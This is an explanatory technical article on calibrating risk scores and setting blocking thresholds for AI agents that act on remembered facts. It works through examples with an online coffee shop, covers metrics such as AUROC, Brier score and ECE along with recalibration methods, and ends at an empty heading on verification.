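# Calibration and blocking thresholds for agent-memory risk scores

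## What a memory risk score is and what it claims to predict

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as placing an order or issuing a refund, instead of only answering questions. The model itself keeps nothing between sessions, so developers give the agent a memory, which is a store where it saves facts, preferences and past results and retrieves them in later sessions.

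Memory spares users from repeating themselves, but it also lets one old mistake cause many new ones. Some developers have responded by adding a gate between memory and action that lets the action proceed, asks for verification or blocks it. Such a gate can use a risk score, a number that should rise with the chance that acting on a memory ends badly. The gate blocks the action when the score reaches a threshold. A score is easy to produce, but whether it tracks real failures depends on which failures one means.

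Suppose an agent handles orders for an online coffee shop. A customer asks for the same beans as last time, and the agent retrieves her address from an earlier conversation and books a courier. Once the courier has the parcel, it is hard to recover. A gate between the retrieval and the booking is the last point at which a wrong address can be fixed just by asking the customer.

### How a remembered address goes wrong

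The entry may be stale because the customer gave her address in March and moved in June. The agent may have extracted it wrongly, for example by saving her sister's address as hers. It may contradict another entry, with nothing to show which is current. Or someone may have planted it by putting an address in a message that the agent read and saved. *AI Agent Memory Governance* (Winks, 2026) calls this memory poisoning and lists it among the risks to companies that use agent memory. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the build-up of hallucinated and obsolete facts to a lack of control over what agents store.

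These faults don't make the entry less relevant to the request. An outdated address is still relevant to the question "where do I ship this?" Makers of memory tools therefore separate relevance from reliability. In an example from *Trust, confidence, and staleness*, part of the documentation for the memory service Mubit, a client company has changed subscription plans. The superseded entry still scores 0.77 for relevance in a search, but 0.31 for reliability. In *AI Memory Confidence Score*, an article for the memory company Mem0, Dutt (2026) describes a hypothetical entry with relevance 0.94 and confidence 0.42, which an agent would do well to verify before acting on it.

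The faults also differ in the traces they leave. Staleness tends to go with age, and contradiction shows up as conflict between entries. A wrong extraction may leave no trace, since the entry is recent, comes from the customer's own message and conflicts with nothing. Similarly, if a customer moved yesterday and told nobody, her entry looks the same as that of a neighbour who stayed, so no score computed from stored fields alone can distinguish the two entries.

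### Four targets for one number

A high score on an address could stand for any of these claims:

- The entry is false: the customer does not live there.
- The entry changes the action: the parcel goes somewhere it would not have gone had the entry been correct or absent.
- The action does harm: the parcel is lost, or a stranger receives it.
- The whole task fails: the customer does not get her coffee, for whatever reason.

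A false entry, a changed action, harm and a failed task don't always occur together. If the customer types her new address into the order, the old entry is false but changes nothing. If the agent ships to the old flat and the new tenant hands the parcel over, the entry has changed the action without doing harm. A true entry can also do harm, as when the customer orders a gift for her mother and the agent sends it to the customer's own address, which it has stored correctly. The task can also fail for reasons unrelated to memory, such as the beans being out of stock or the bank declining the card.

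A memory gate is mainly meant to prevent memory-caused failures, which would not have happened if the memory had been correct or absent. The misdirected gift is one, because the agent would have had to ask for the address if it had not remembered one, but the out-of-stock beans are not. Telling the two kinds of failure apart requires knowing what the agent would have done with a correct memory or none, which an ordinary delivery log does not record.

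Some invented figures illustrate how far the targets can diverge, leaving out the gift case for simplicity. Suppose that in 1,000 orders the agent retrieves a false address 125 times. In 80 of those cases the false address changes the destination, and in 50 of the 80 the parcel is lost or reaches a stranger. Another 70 orders, all with correct addresses, fail because of stock or payment problems. The retrieved address is then false in 12.5% of orders, changes the action in 8% and causes harm in 5%, while the task fails in 12%. A score that gave the exact probability of falsity would, if read as the probability of harm, be 2.5 times too high on average. False addresses and task failures are almost equally common, but only 50 orders involve both.

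### Counting a gate's errors

Suppose the shop puts a gate in front of the same 1,000 orders, and "failure" means harm, either a lost parcel or one delivered to a stranger.

| | Harm if allowed | No harm if allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Gate lets through | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all scored actions that would fail if allowed (here 50 of 1,000, or 5%). The miss rate is the share of would-be failures that the gate lets through (10 of 50, or 20%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks (95 of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of blocked actions that would have failed (40 of 135, or about 30%), so most of the shipments this gate blocks would have been fine.

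Accuracy is a poor measure of a gate when failures are rare. This gate is right in 895 of 1,000 cases, but one that never blocked anything would be right in 950, because only 50 of them are failures.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If the miss rate stays at 20% and the false-alarm rate at 10%, but only 1% of 1,000 orders are headed for harm, the gate blocks 107 orders, of which 8 would have gone wrong, a precision of 7.5%. A developer who tests the same gate by planting harmful addresses in half of the 1,000 orders gets 400 correct blocks out of 450, a precision of 89%. Precision measured on planted faults is therefore weak evidence of precision in the shop unless the two base rates match.

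Precision also depends on the choice of target. If 90 of the 135 blocked orders carried a false address, the gate's precision is 67% at finding false entries and 30% at preventing harm, and a maker could truthfully publish either number. In live use, the gate stops the shipments in the top row of the table, so nobody learns which 40 would have gone wrong.

### Sgraal's interface

Sgraal is a service with this kind of gate. Its maker describes its purpose on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, as "Block hallucinations, stop drift, prove what's safe to act on." The description covers two targets, since hallucination and drift concern whether an entry is false, while "safe to act on" concerns whether using it could cause harm.

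Before an action, the developer's code sends Sgraal each memory's text, type and age in days, along with values for how trustworthy its source is, how much sources conflict and how many things depend on it. The code also sends the business domain and whether the action is reversible. Sgraal returns a risk score from 0 to 100 and one of four decisions: use the memory, warn, ask the user or block. In one of Sgraal's own examples, the memory is a 30-day-old address with source trust 0.9, conflict 0.1 and two dependents, and the action is an irreversible one in customer support. The developer types in the trust and conflict values in that example, and so makes part of the judgement that the score appears to automate before calling Sgraal.

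The inputs make it unclear what the score predicts. Age, source trust and conflict help indicate whether an entry is false, while the number of dependents and the reversibility of the action affect how much damage a false entry could do. If the score combines all of them, as the interface suggests, a 60 may mean a doubtful entry that could do little damage or a fairly sound one that could do a lot if it were false. Such a score can be a sensible basis for a decision, but it is not the probability of a specific event.

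Developers also choose how strictly to apply the four decisions. By default, Sgraal's guard stops a function only on "block"; on "ask the user", it logs a warning and lets the function run. One setting also stops the function on "ask the user", and a stricter one stops it on "warn" too. The Mem0 integration, in its simplest form, is the strictest and returns only memories cleared for use. The same score can therefore be used in several gates, each with its own miss rate and false-alarm rate. The sample call for the Mem0 integration includes only the text of each memory and a relevance score, with no age, trust or conflict values, and Sgraal does not explain there what it uses instead.

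Version 0.3.2 adds an edge mode that runs without a network connection, which Sgraal proposes for medical devices, among other uses. Edge mode computes the score from five signals and has built-in thresholds by memory type. The documentation gives only two, 13 for identity and 47 for tool state, the type it assigns to facts such as a customer's current plan. A score of 20 is above the identity threshold but well below the one for tool state. The identity threshold may be lower because mistakes about identity do more harm, or because identity entries usually score lower. Sgraal gives neither reason, and it does not document how it chose the values or which of the decisions they trigger. The remembered address in its example has the type "preference", for which it lists no threshold.

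The package pages for the main client and for its integrations with Mem0 and LangChain, a framework for building agents, describe no test of the score against outcomes. The sample results for LangChain show one memory as safe at 12.4 and another as blocked at 82.1, but these only illustrate the output format. The project also has a code repository, so a test may exist elsewhere. It would probably be based on few real outcomes, because DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, counts 12 downloads of the main package a week.

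### Where the weights and thresholds come from

According to Dutt, Mem0 has no built-in numeric confidence field that a developer can query, so developers have to supply their own scores. They can also describe in plain language what the system should refuse to store. In Dutt's example, it rejects the remark that tests "have been flaky lately". She assigns her own scores to two entries, 0.3 for a lesson seen once and 0.9 for one seen five times, and keeps only results at 0.7 or above. After two more sightings, she raises the weaker entry to 0.85 by hand. She presents these as teaching values, and her article reports no test of its own. She also warns that no universal threshold exists and that an uncalibrated score is not a probability. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

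Popoto's *Tuning Magic Numbers*, a guide to some 25 constants in a Python library for agent memory, takes a more systematic approach. The developers began with what they call "reasonable guesses" and then swept each constant by trying four to seven values on a set of scenarios while holding the others fixed. The hand-made scenarios are small. One has 13 facts of varying importance, and another has a chain of four linked items among five distractors. A generator adds 50 more scenarios, with 70% used to choose values and 30% to check them. A full sweep takes 648 evaluations and about five seconds.

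The sweep optimises retrieval. Popoto rates the sensitivity of each constant by its effect on nDCG, which measures how well a system places relevant results near the top of a list. By that measure, the confidence that the library assigns to a new memory hardly matters, since the default is 0.5 and any value from 0.1 to 0.9 is within the optimal range. The threshold for surfacing a memory has the same default and range. This is reassuring for a search tool, but it leaves the right confidence undetermined for a gate, which should treat a new address with a confidence of 0.1 very differently from one with 0.9. The guide lists calibration error among its metrics but gives no figure for it.

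Zhang and colleagues, a team at the software company Workday, give the fullest account of how they arrived at a threshold. Their system, A-MAC, places its gate at the entrance to the store and decides whether the agent should save a candidate memory in the first place. The score is a weighted sum,

S = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T,

in which every term lies between 0 and 1 and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. U is a language model's rating of future usefulness. C measures how closely the wording matches the conversation, N how much the candidate differs from what the store already holds, and R how recent it is, with a half-life of about 69 hours. T is a fixed preference for lasting kinds of information, such as identity, over passing ones. The agent saves the memory if S reaches the threshold. The team searched over combinations of weights and over thresholds between 0.3 and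 0.6, using labelled conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark for long-term conversational memory, and kept the combination with the best F1 in cross-validation. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and recall is the share of memories worth saving that the system does save.) The threshold came out at 0.55. On 225 test candidates, precision was 0.417 and recall 0.972, so more than half of what the system admitted did not deserve a place by the benchmark's labels.

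Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.583 on the whole test set, but 0.482 on its 127 personal items and 0.338 on its 98 professional ones. The F1 of pooled data always lies between the values for its parts, so they must have calculated the split scores differently, but they don't explain how.

The larger limitation here is that the label records whether a memory was worth saving, which is none of the four targets. An address is nearly always worth saving but may be wrong by the next order. C, the term closest to a check on truth, compares the memory with what someone said, so a faithful record of an outdated statement gets the highest score. Removing C lowered F1 by only 0.015, compared with 0.107 for removing the preference for lasting kinds of information. The weights that best predict whether a memory is worth saving may be poor at predicting a lost parcel.

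Other makers adjust their scores according to how memories perform in use. Mubit computes an entry's reliability from the outcomes agents report after using it, how widely its lesson applies, how recent it is, and whether a developer has declared it verified in live use. Known contradictions lower the score. Mubit advises verifying entries of low reliability before acting on them, but its documentation gives neither a threshold for "low" nor the weights of these factors. MemClaw's *Governance* describes a similar loop in which agents report success, failure or partial success and the platform adjusts the weights of the memories they used. MemClaw uses "trust" to mean an agent's level of access, which is unrelated to whether a memory is right. Neither maker reports in these documents whether the adjusted numbers predict later failures.

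Learning from outcomes ties the scores more closely to real events, but it also mixes the accuracy of an entry with the success of the task. By default, Mubit credits feedback to all the entries the agent recalled for its most recent call. If the courier loses a parcel and the shop reports a failure, the customer's address and her taste for dark roast are both marked down, though both are correct. If the tenant at her old flat passes the parcel on and the shop reports a success, the false address gets credit. Developers can avoid some of this by naming the entries that deserve the credit. Mubit also records no outcome automatically, on the grounds that a technically successful response from the model is not evidence of the memory's quality.

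The amount of feedback that such learning needs is seldom stated, but AMFS, another memory store for agents, specifies at least 20 entries with linked outcomes before it learns to rank results, and 5 for each type of outcome before it adjusts confidence. With the gate from the table in place, the coffee shop would see 10 harmful deliveries in every 1,000 orders, so it would need about 500 orders to collect 5.

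## Calibration and discrimination, and how to test each

Once a developer has settled on a definition of failure and recorded some outcomes, there are two things to find out about a risk score. One is whether its numbers mean what they appear to mean. A score is calibrated if, for every value s that it takes,

P(failure | score = s) = s,

so that 30% of the actions scored at 0.3 fail. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, a medical paper, uses this definition. The other is discrimination, or how well the score ranks failures above non-failures. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every failure outscores every non-failure.

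A score can be calibrated only for a particular target, such as a false address or a lost parcel. Dividing a score from 0 to 100, like Sgraal's, by 100 doesn't make it a probability, although the score can still rank actions well. Most methods for testing calibration and discrimination come from medicine and weather forecasting, where forecasters have long had outcomes to check against.

### Two scores for the same 1,000 actions

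Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 100 fail. Score A gives 0.9 to 200 actions, 90 of which fail, and 0.3 to the other 800, 10 of which fail. Score B gives 0.1 to every action.

Pairing each of the 100 failures with each of the 900 non-failures makes 90,000 pairs. Under score A, the failure has the higher score in 90 × 790 = 71,100 of them, and 17,800 pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (71,100 + 8,900) / 90,000, or 0.889. Under score B every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

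Calibration reverses the order. Of the actions that A scores at 0.9, only 45% fail, and of those at 0.3, only 1.25%. B puts the risk at 10%, and 10% fail, so B is perfectly calibrated and also useless, because no threshold can separate one action from another. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, is sensitive to both properties, and lower is better. For A it is

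(90 × 0.1² + 110 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.7² + 790 × 0.3²) / 1,000 = 0.166,

and for B it is 0.090. By this measure, a score that ranks nothing beats one that ranks well.

The remedy for A is to replace 0.9 with 0.45 and 0.3 with 0.0125. This brings its Brier score down to 0.059 and leaves AUROC at 0.889. AUROC depends only on which of two scores is larger, and a strictly increasing rescaling never changes that. (The word "strictly" matters, because a rescaling that maps two different scores to the same value creates a tie.)

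Because of the same property, rescaling can ruin calibration without changing AUROC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing its probabilities by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, but doctors who relied on the result would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

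Milder versions of this happen in practice. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of cardiovascular risk in 2 million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Someone choosing by AUROC alone would have picked NICE Framingham, which selects almost twice as many men.

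### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist A. H. Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, write the parts out for a score that takes a few distinct values. Let nₖ of the n actions have the score sₖ, let oₖ be the share of those that fail, and let ō be the base rate. Then

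- reliability = Σ (nₖ/n)(sₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Reliability is a penalty, despite its name, and a calibrated score has a reliability of zero. Resolution is the variance of the failure rate across score values, as *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) puts it, and more is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. For score A,

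- reliability = 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.45)² + 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.0125)² = 0.1066
- resolution = 0.2 × (0.45 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0.0125 − 0.1)² = 0.0306
- uncertainty = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

| | Score A | Score A, recalibrated | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| Reliability | 0.1066 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0306 | 0.0306 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.166 | 0.059 | 0.090 |

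According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability, because otherwise a constant forecast of the base rate does better. Score A fails this test before recalibration, though it contains all the information its recalibrated version uses.

Dimitriadis and colleagues found the same problem in a real forecast. They examined 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, including those of the European weather centre's ensemble, which they call world-leading. The ensemble's Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast and the 0.234 of a simple forecast based on past climate. The ensemble discriminated better than the climate-based forecast (0.044 against 0.032 on their version of resolution), but its miscalibration was three times as large, so its overall score was worse.

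A Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate of failure. A constant forecast of the base rate gets 0.25 when half of all actions fail and 0.0099 when 1% do, so a maker that reports "a Brier score of 0.01" for rare failures may have a risk score that predicts no better than the constant forecast. The scaled Brier score corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the risk score's Brier score to the constant forecast's, which gives −0.84 for A, 0 for B and 0.34 for recalibrated A.

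Murphy's formula is exact only for scores with distinct, repeated values. Most scores are continuous, and sorting them into bins leaves a remainder. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid bins by using isotonic regression (explained below). Prati and Johari (2026) also state a version without bins in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*.

### Four levels of calibration

A risk score can match outcomes on average and still be wrong for nearly every action. In *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models*, Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015) therefore distinguish mean, weak, moderate and strong calibration. Each level implies the one before it and takes a more demanding test.

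**Mean calibration** requires the average score to equal the failure rate. Score A averages 0.42 and the failure rate is 0.10, so over 1,000 actions it predicts 420 failures where 100 occur. This test needs the fewest outcomes, but even a badly ranked score can pass it. For example, a score that gave 0 to every failure and 0.111 to every non-failure would pass, even though it ranks every failure below every non-failure.

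**Weak calibration** adds that the scores must not be too spread out or too close together. To test it, the developer fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the score,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)),

where p is the fitted probability of failure. The calibration slope is b, with a target of 1. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is held at 1, with a target of 0. A negative intercept means that the score overestimates risk. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they are too timid.

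Score A has an intercept of −2.67 and a slope of 1.37. Correcting the intercept alone would change its two values to 0.38 and 0.03. These average 0.10, which matches the overall failure rate, but the risky group fails 45% of the time and the safe group 1.25%. The slope is above 1 because the score's values for the two groups are too close together. Van Calster and colleagues describe the more familiar pattern, a slope below 1, in a model of coronary artery disease. When researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so its estimates were too high overall and too extreme.

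**Moderate calibration**, as defined above, means that the failure rate equals the score at every score value. The usual test is a reliability diagram. The developer groups the actions by score and plots each group's failure rate against its average score. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration. Score A's two points, (0.9, 0.45) and (0.3, 0.0125), are both far below the diagonal.

With continuous scores, the calibration diagram depends on how the scores are grouped. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one of the Niamey forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different diagrams from the same 86 days. Their alternative uses isotonic regression to choose the groups and adds a band showing how far a perfectly calibrated score would stray from the diagonal by chance. Any plotting method still needs enough data. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of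 200 events and 200 non-events for a precise curve, and consider it defensible to check only the intercept and slope in small datasets. At the coffee shop's base rate of 5%, collecting 200 failures would take about 4,000 orders with the gate switched off.

Van Calster and colleagues prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated score have at least as much net benefit, at any risk threshold, as treating everyone or treating no one. Net benefit weighs correct interventions against unnecessary ones. Score B meets this guarantee because a gate using it blocks either everything or nothing. Moderate calibration therefore protects against harm but doesn't make a score useful.

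**Strong calibration** requires the score to match the failure rate for every combination of inputs, such as a 30-day-old address with source trust 0.9 and two dependents. Van Calster and colleagues call this utopian. Checking calibration within groups that matter is a realistic step toward it.

### Memory types and action types

Suppose the 200 riskiest actions, now recalibrated to a score of 0.45, are 100 shipments to remembered addresses, of which 70 fail, and 100 repeat orders of a remembered coffee, of which 20 fail. In total, 90 of the 200 fail, so the reliability diagram looks perfect. But the score is far too low for shipments and more than twice the actual failure rate for repeat orders.

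Pooling action types can also make discrimination look better than it is. Suppose instead that the 200 actions with the higher score are all shipments and the other 800 are all product lookups. The AUROC over all 1,000 actions is still 0.889, but within each type every action has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The score only distinguishes shipments from lookups, which the developer could have done without it.

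A developer should repeat the tests for each memory type and each action type. For Sgraal's edge mode, the results would help explain why the threshold is lower for identity than for tool state. If equal scores correspond to equal failure rates for both memory types, only a difference in the consequences of errors can justify the different thresholds.

Hospitals already check the calibration of deployed scores by subgroup. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* tests a score called MUST-Plus by race, gender, hospital and type of insurer, and corrects for the number of comparisons. Each split leaves fewer failures per group. A hundred failures across five memory types leave about 20 for each type, which is enough for a rough comparison of averages but far too few for a calibration curve.

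### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes a reliability diagram in one number. It is the mean gap between each bin's average score and its failure rate, weighted by the number of actions in the bin. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.2875 = 0.32 for score A and zero for score B.

That zero shows why a low ECE is a good sign only alongside evidence of discrimination. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on tabular data. The entry with the best average rank on a related calibration index does not use its inputs and always predicts the overall rate.

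ECE also depends on how the scores are binned. Suppose 500 actions score 0.05 and another 500 score 0.15, and 50 fail in each group. With ten bins of equal width, ECE is 0.05. With five, both groups fall into the bin from 0 to 0.2, their errors cancel, and ECE is zero. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) found that even 15 bins understated the error for some models and datasets.

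Small samples usually inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score gives 200 actions probabilities close to 10%, and the actions are sorted into ten bins of 20. Each bin should contain two failures but will often contain none or four, so chance alone produces an average gap of about 5 percentage points between predicted and observed failure rates. With 2,000 actions, the gap falls to about 1.7 points. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports systematically large calibration errors from a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated image classifier, each with 200 cases and 15 equal-width bins.

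Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that hold equal numbers of cases and an estimator that corrects for bias. They used standard ECE and their own version to select a recalibration method for each of ten image classifiers, then compared the selections with those from a more careful estimate. Standard ECE matched for three classifiers and their version for seven. They also found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive an optimal number from bounds on the bias.

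A simpler safeguard for a developer with few outcomes is to treat the stated probabilities as true, draw random outcomes from them many times, and calculate ECE for each draw. If the observed ECE lies within the range of the simulated values, the test has found no evidence of miscalibration. With only 200 actions, however, it could hardly detect anything but severe miscalibration.

### Precision and recall when failures are rare

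Common advice is to replace AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) when failures are rare. The curve plots precision against recall, the share of would-be failures that the gate blocks, over all thresholds. The usual approximation to the area multiplies the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there, then adds the products. Blocking A's 200 riskier actions gives a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.9, and blocking the rest raises recall to 1 at a precision of 0.1. A's area is therefore 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.415. B's area is 0.1, the base rate.

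Like precision, AUPRC changes with the base rate. If A's miss rate and false-alarm rate stay fixed, its AUPRC is 0.063 when 1% of actions fail and 0.84 when half do. Its AUROC is 0.889 in both cases.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues, against the standard advice, that the choice between the two measures should depend on how people use the score, not on how rare failures are. When a failure is ranked just below a non-failure, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. Mistakes at the top matter most if reviewers see only the top few actions, but failures with low scores matter more if missing one would do serious harm.

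AUPRC's greater weight on the top of the ranking also affects groups unequally. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with failure rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly picked whichever change most improved AUPRC. The changes favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the experiment, ranking within the 1% group got worse. A developer who tuned a memory score this way might improve it for error-prone tool states while making it worse for identity facts that rarely cause trouble.

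Precision at the gate's actual threshold is still worth reporting because it reflects how often the gate's blocks are unnecessary. AUROC is easier to interpret as a measure of discrimination, though Van Calster and colleagues caution that no AUROC value is high enough to show that a model is useful.

### Recalibration

Recalibration fits a mapping from raw scores to probabilities without changing the scorer. It needs one set of scored actions with known outcomes to fit the mapping and a separate set to test it.

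**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(γs + δ)),

where γ is negative for a risk score. The fit chooses γ and δ to minimise log-loss, which charges each action the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve assigned to what actually happened. The curve is the right shape if the scores of failures and of non-failures both follow normal distributions with the same variance. As a result, Platt scaling can distort probabilities that were already calibrated.

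**Beta calibration** has three parameters and works on scores between 0 and 1. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives a formula that amounts to

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c + a ln s − b ln(1 − s).

This method can leave a good score unchanged, because setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 returns the original score. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out this advantage.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. Suppose five actions have scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and those at 30 and 50 fail. With failure coded as 1, the outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. They drop from 1 to 0 between scores 30 and 40, so the algorithm replaces those two outcomes with their average, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

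For score A, which has only two values, all three methods return 0.45 and 0.0125. With continuous scores and few failures, they can differ widely. Isotonic regression overfits most easily. In the five-action example, it turns a single failure at 50 into a predicted failure probability of 1. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it, so a low ECE on that data is no evidence of good calibration. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) reports that isotonic regression tends to outperform Platt scaling only when there is enough data to avoid overfitting.

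Platt scaling has only two parameters, so its curve is more likely to have the wrong shape than to overfit. It does overfit when the few known failures all happen to score higher than the non-failures, because the best-fitting curve is then a vertical step. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes Platt's remedy, which is to replace the outcomes 1 and 0 with less extreme targets. With 5 failures and 95 non-failures, the targets are 6/7 and 1/97. Beta calibration has one more parameter, so it probably needs somewhat more failures than Platt scaling but far fewer than isotonic regression.

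Manokhin and Grønhaug provide the broadest comparison of the three. Beta calibration improved log-loss in 67.1% of cases and Platt scaling in 49.8%. Isotonic regression made log-loss slightly worse on average but improved the Brier score by 3.74%, probably because it can output a probability of exactly 0, which makes log-loss infinite if the action then fails. The strongest classifiers rarely gained from any method. These results may understate how much recalibration can help a memory score. The classifiers lost training data to the calibration step, whereas a formula with hand-set weights needs no training data and probably starts out worse calibrated.

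For a developer with a few dozen failures, the cautious choice is to correct the intercept first and add a slope only if it clearly improves predictions on held-out actions. The outcomes must also come from the setting where the score will be used. If a tester recalibrates score A on a set where half the actions fail by design, the two values become 0.88 and 0.10 instead of 0.45 and 0.0125, and the error does not show up in AUROC.

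A single increasing map can't improve the ranking, and no map can fix score B. Using a separate map for each type of action can sometimes improve the ranking. In the example of shipments and repeat orders, splitting 0.45 into 0.70 and 0.20 raises AUROC from 0.889 to 0.917 because the developer has added information that the score left out.

### Whether ranking is enough

Some gates only decide which actions a person checks first. This job depends only on discrimination, so calibrating the score doesn't help. If the shop's staff can check 200 of 1,000 actions, they take the 200 with the highest scores. With score A, they check the same 200 before and after recalibration and catch 90 of the 100 failures. With score B, they would have to pick at random and would catch about 20.

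With enough labelled outcomes, a developer can choose a blocking threshold by trying every cutoff on the raw scale and keeping the one with the lowest total cost of errors. Van Calster and colleagues note that rescaling the scores doesn't change this lowest cost, as long as the ranking is preserved. So in principle a developer can set a sensible threshold on a score from 0 to 100 without converting it to a probability.

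However, a threshold derived from costs alone is a probability, so applying it to an uncalibrated score can cause serious errors. Suppose the costs imply that the shop should block any action with at least a 20% chance of failure. Raw score A is never below 0.3, so the gate blocks all 1,000 actions. After recalibration it blocks 200. Searching for the best raw threshold avoids this mistake, but it amounts to calibration at a single point, because it uses the same outcomes to find where the failure rate crosses 20%. The developer must also repeat the search whenever the costs change. A shop that sells €15 bags of beans and €2,000 espresso machines needs at least two thresholds, and the same calibrated probabilities would work with both.

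When stakes are unequal, ranking by score isn't enough for reviews either. A 45% chance of losing a €15 parcel has an expected loss of €6.75, while a 1.25% chance of losing a €2,000 machine has an expected loss of €25. Staff who work down the list by score would check the parcel first, even though the machine has the larger expected loss.

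## Deriving a blocking threshold from the costs of error

Expected loss can set the blocking threshold as well as the order of a review queue. Suppose a calibrated score gives an action a probability p of ending in harm. Let θ be the cost of that harm and κ the cost of a block, including staff time, delay and the customer's irritation. Allowing the action costs pθ on average. If a block costs κ whether or not the action would have done harm, the gate should block when pθ > κ, or

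p > κ/θ.

If the shop instead pays κ only for needless blocks, because customers are grateful when it catches a real mistake, a block costs (1 − p)κ on average. The gate should then block when pθ > (1 − p)κ, or

p > κ/(κ + θ).

If a block costs the coffee shop €5, κ/θ is 0.10 for a €50 box of coffee and 0.0025 for a €2,000 espresso machine. The other formula gives 0.091 and 0.0025, so the choice of formula matters little when harm costs far more than a block.

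At a 2% chance of harm, the gate should therefore allow the coffee shipment and block the machine shipment, even if both are going to the same remembered address. This is a reason to doubt thresholds set by memory type alone, like those in Sgraal's edge mode, unless the score already includes the stakes.

Chow (1970) derived this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of guessing. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should reject when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds c. With costs measured in units of θ, c is κ/θ. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that can vary from case to case, as the two parcels require.

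### Getting the costs and the probability right

Both formulas are special cases of a rule in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The threshold equals the shop's loss from blocking a harmless action divided by the sum of that loss and its gain from blocking a harmful one, each compared with allowing the action. If every block costs €5 and a harmful action would cost €50, blocking the harmful action gains €45, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 45) = 0.10.

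Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A shop using κ/θ would make this mistake if it counted the lost profit from a cancelled sale in κ but left that profit out of θ, since a lost parcel usually loses the profit too. In Elkan's example of costs that vary by transaction, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, earns 2% on each legitimate payment it approves and loses the full amount of each fraudulent one. These figures imply that the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 23%, and a $2,000 payment when it exceeds about 2.9%.

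The probability must also refer to the event that costs θ. In the shop's earlier figures, 125 orders in 1,000 used a false address and 50 of those ended in harm, so acting on a false address costs 0.4θ on average. If a score gives the probability that an address is false, the threshold for the €50 box rises from 0.10 to 5/20, or 0.25. The threshold also rises if blocking prevents only some of the harm. If half the customers confirm a wrong address when asked, a block saves half as much and the threshold doubles.

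### Verification as a third option

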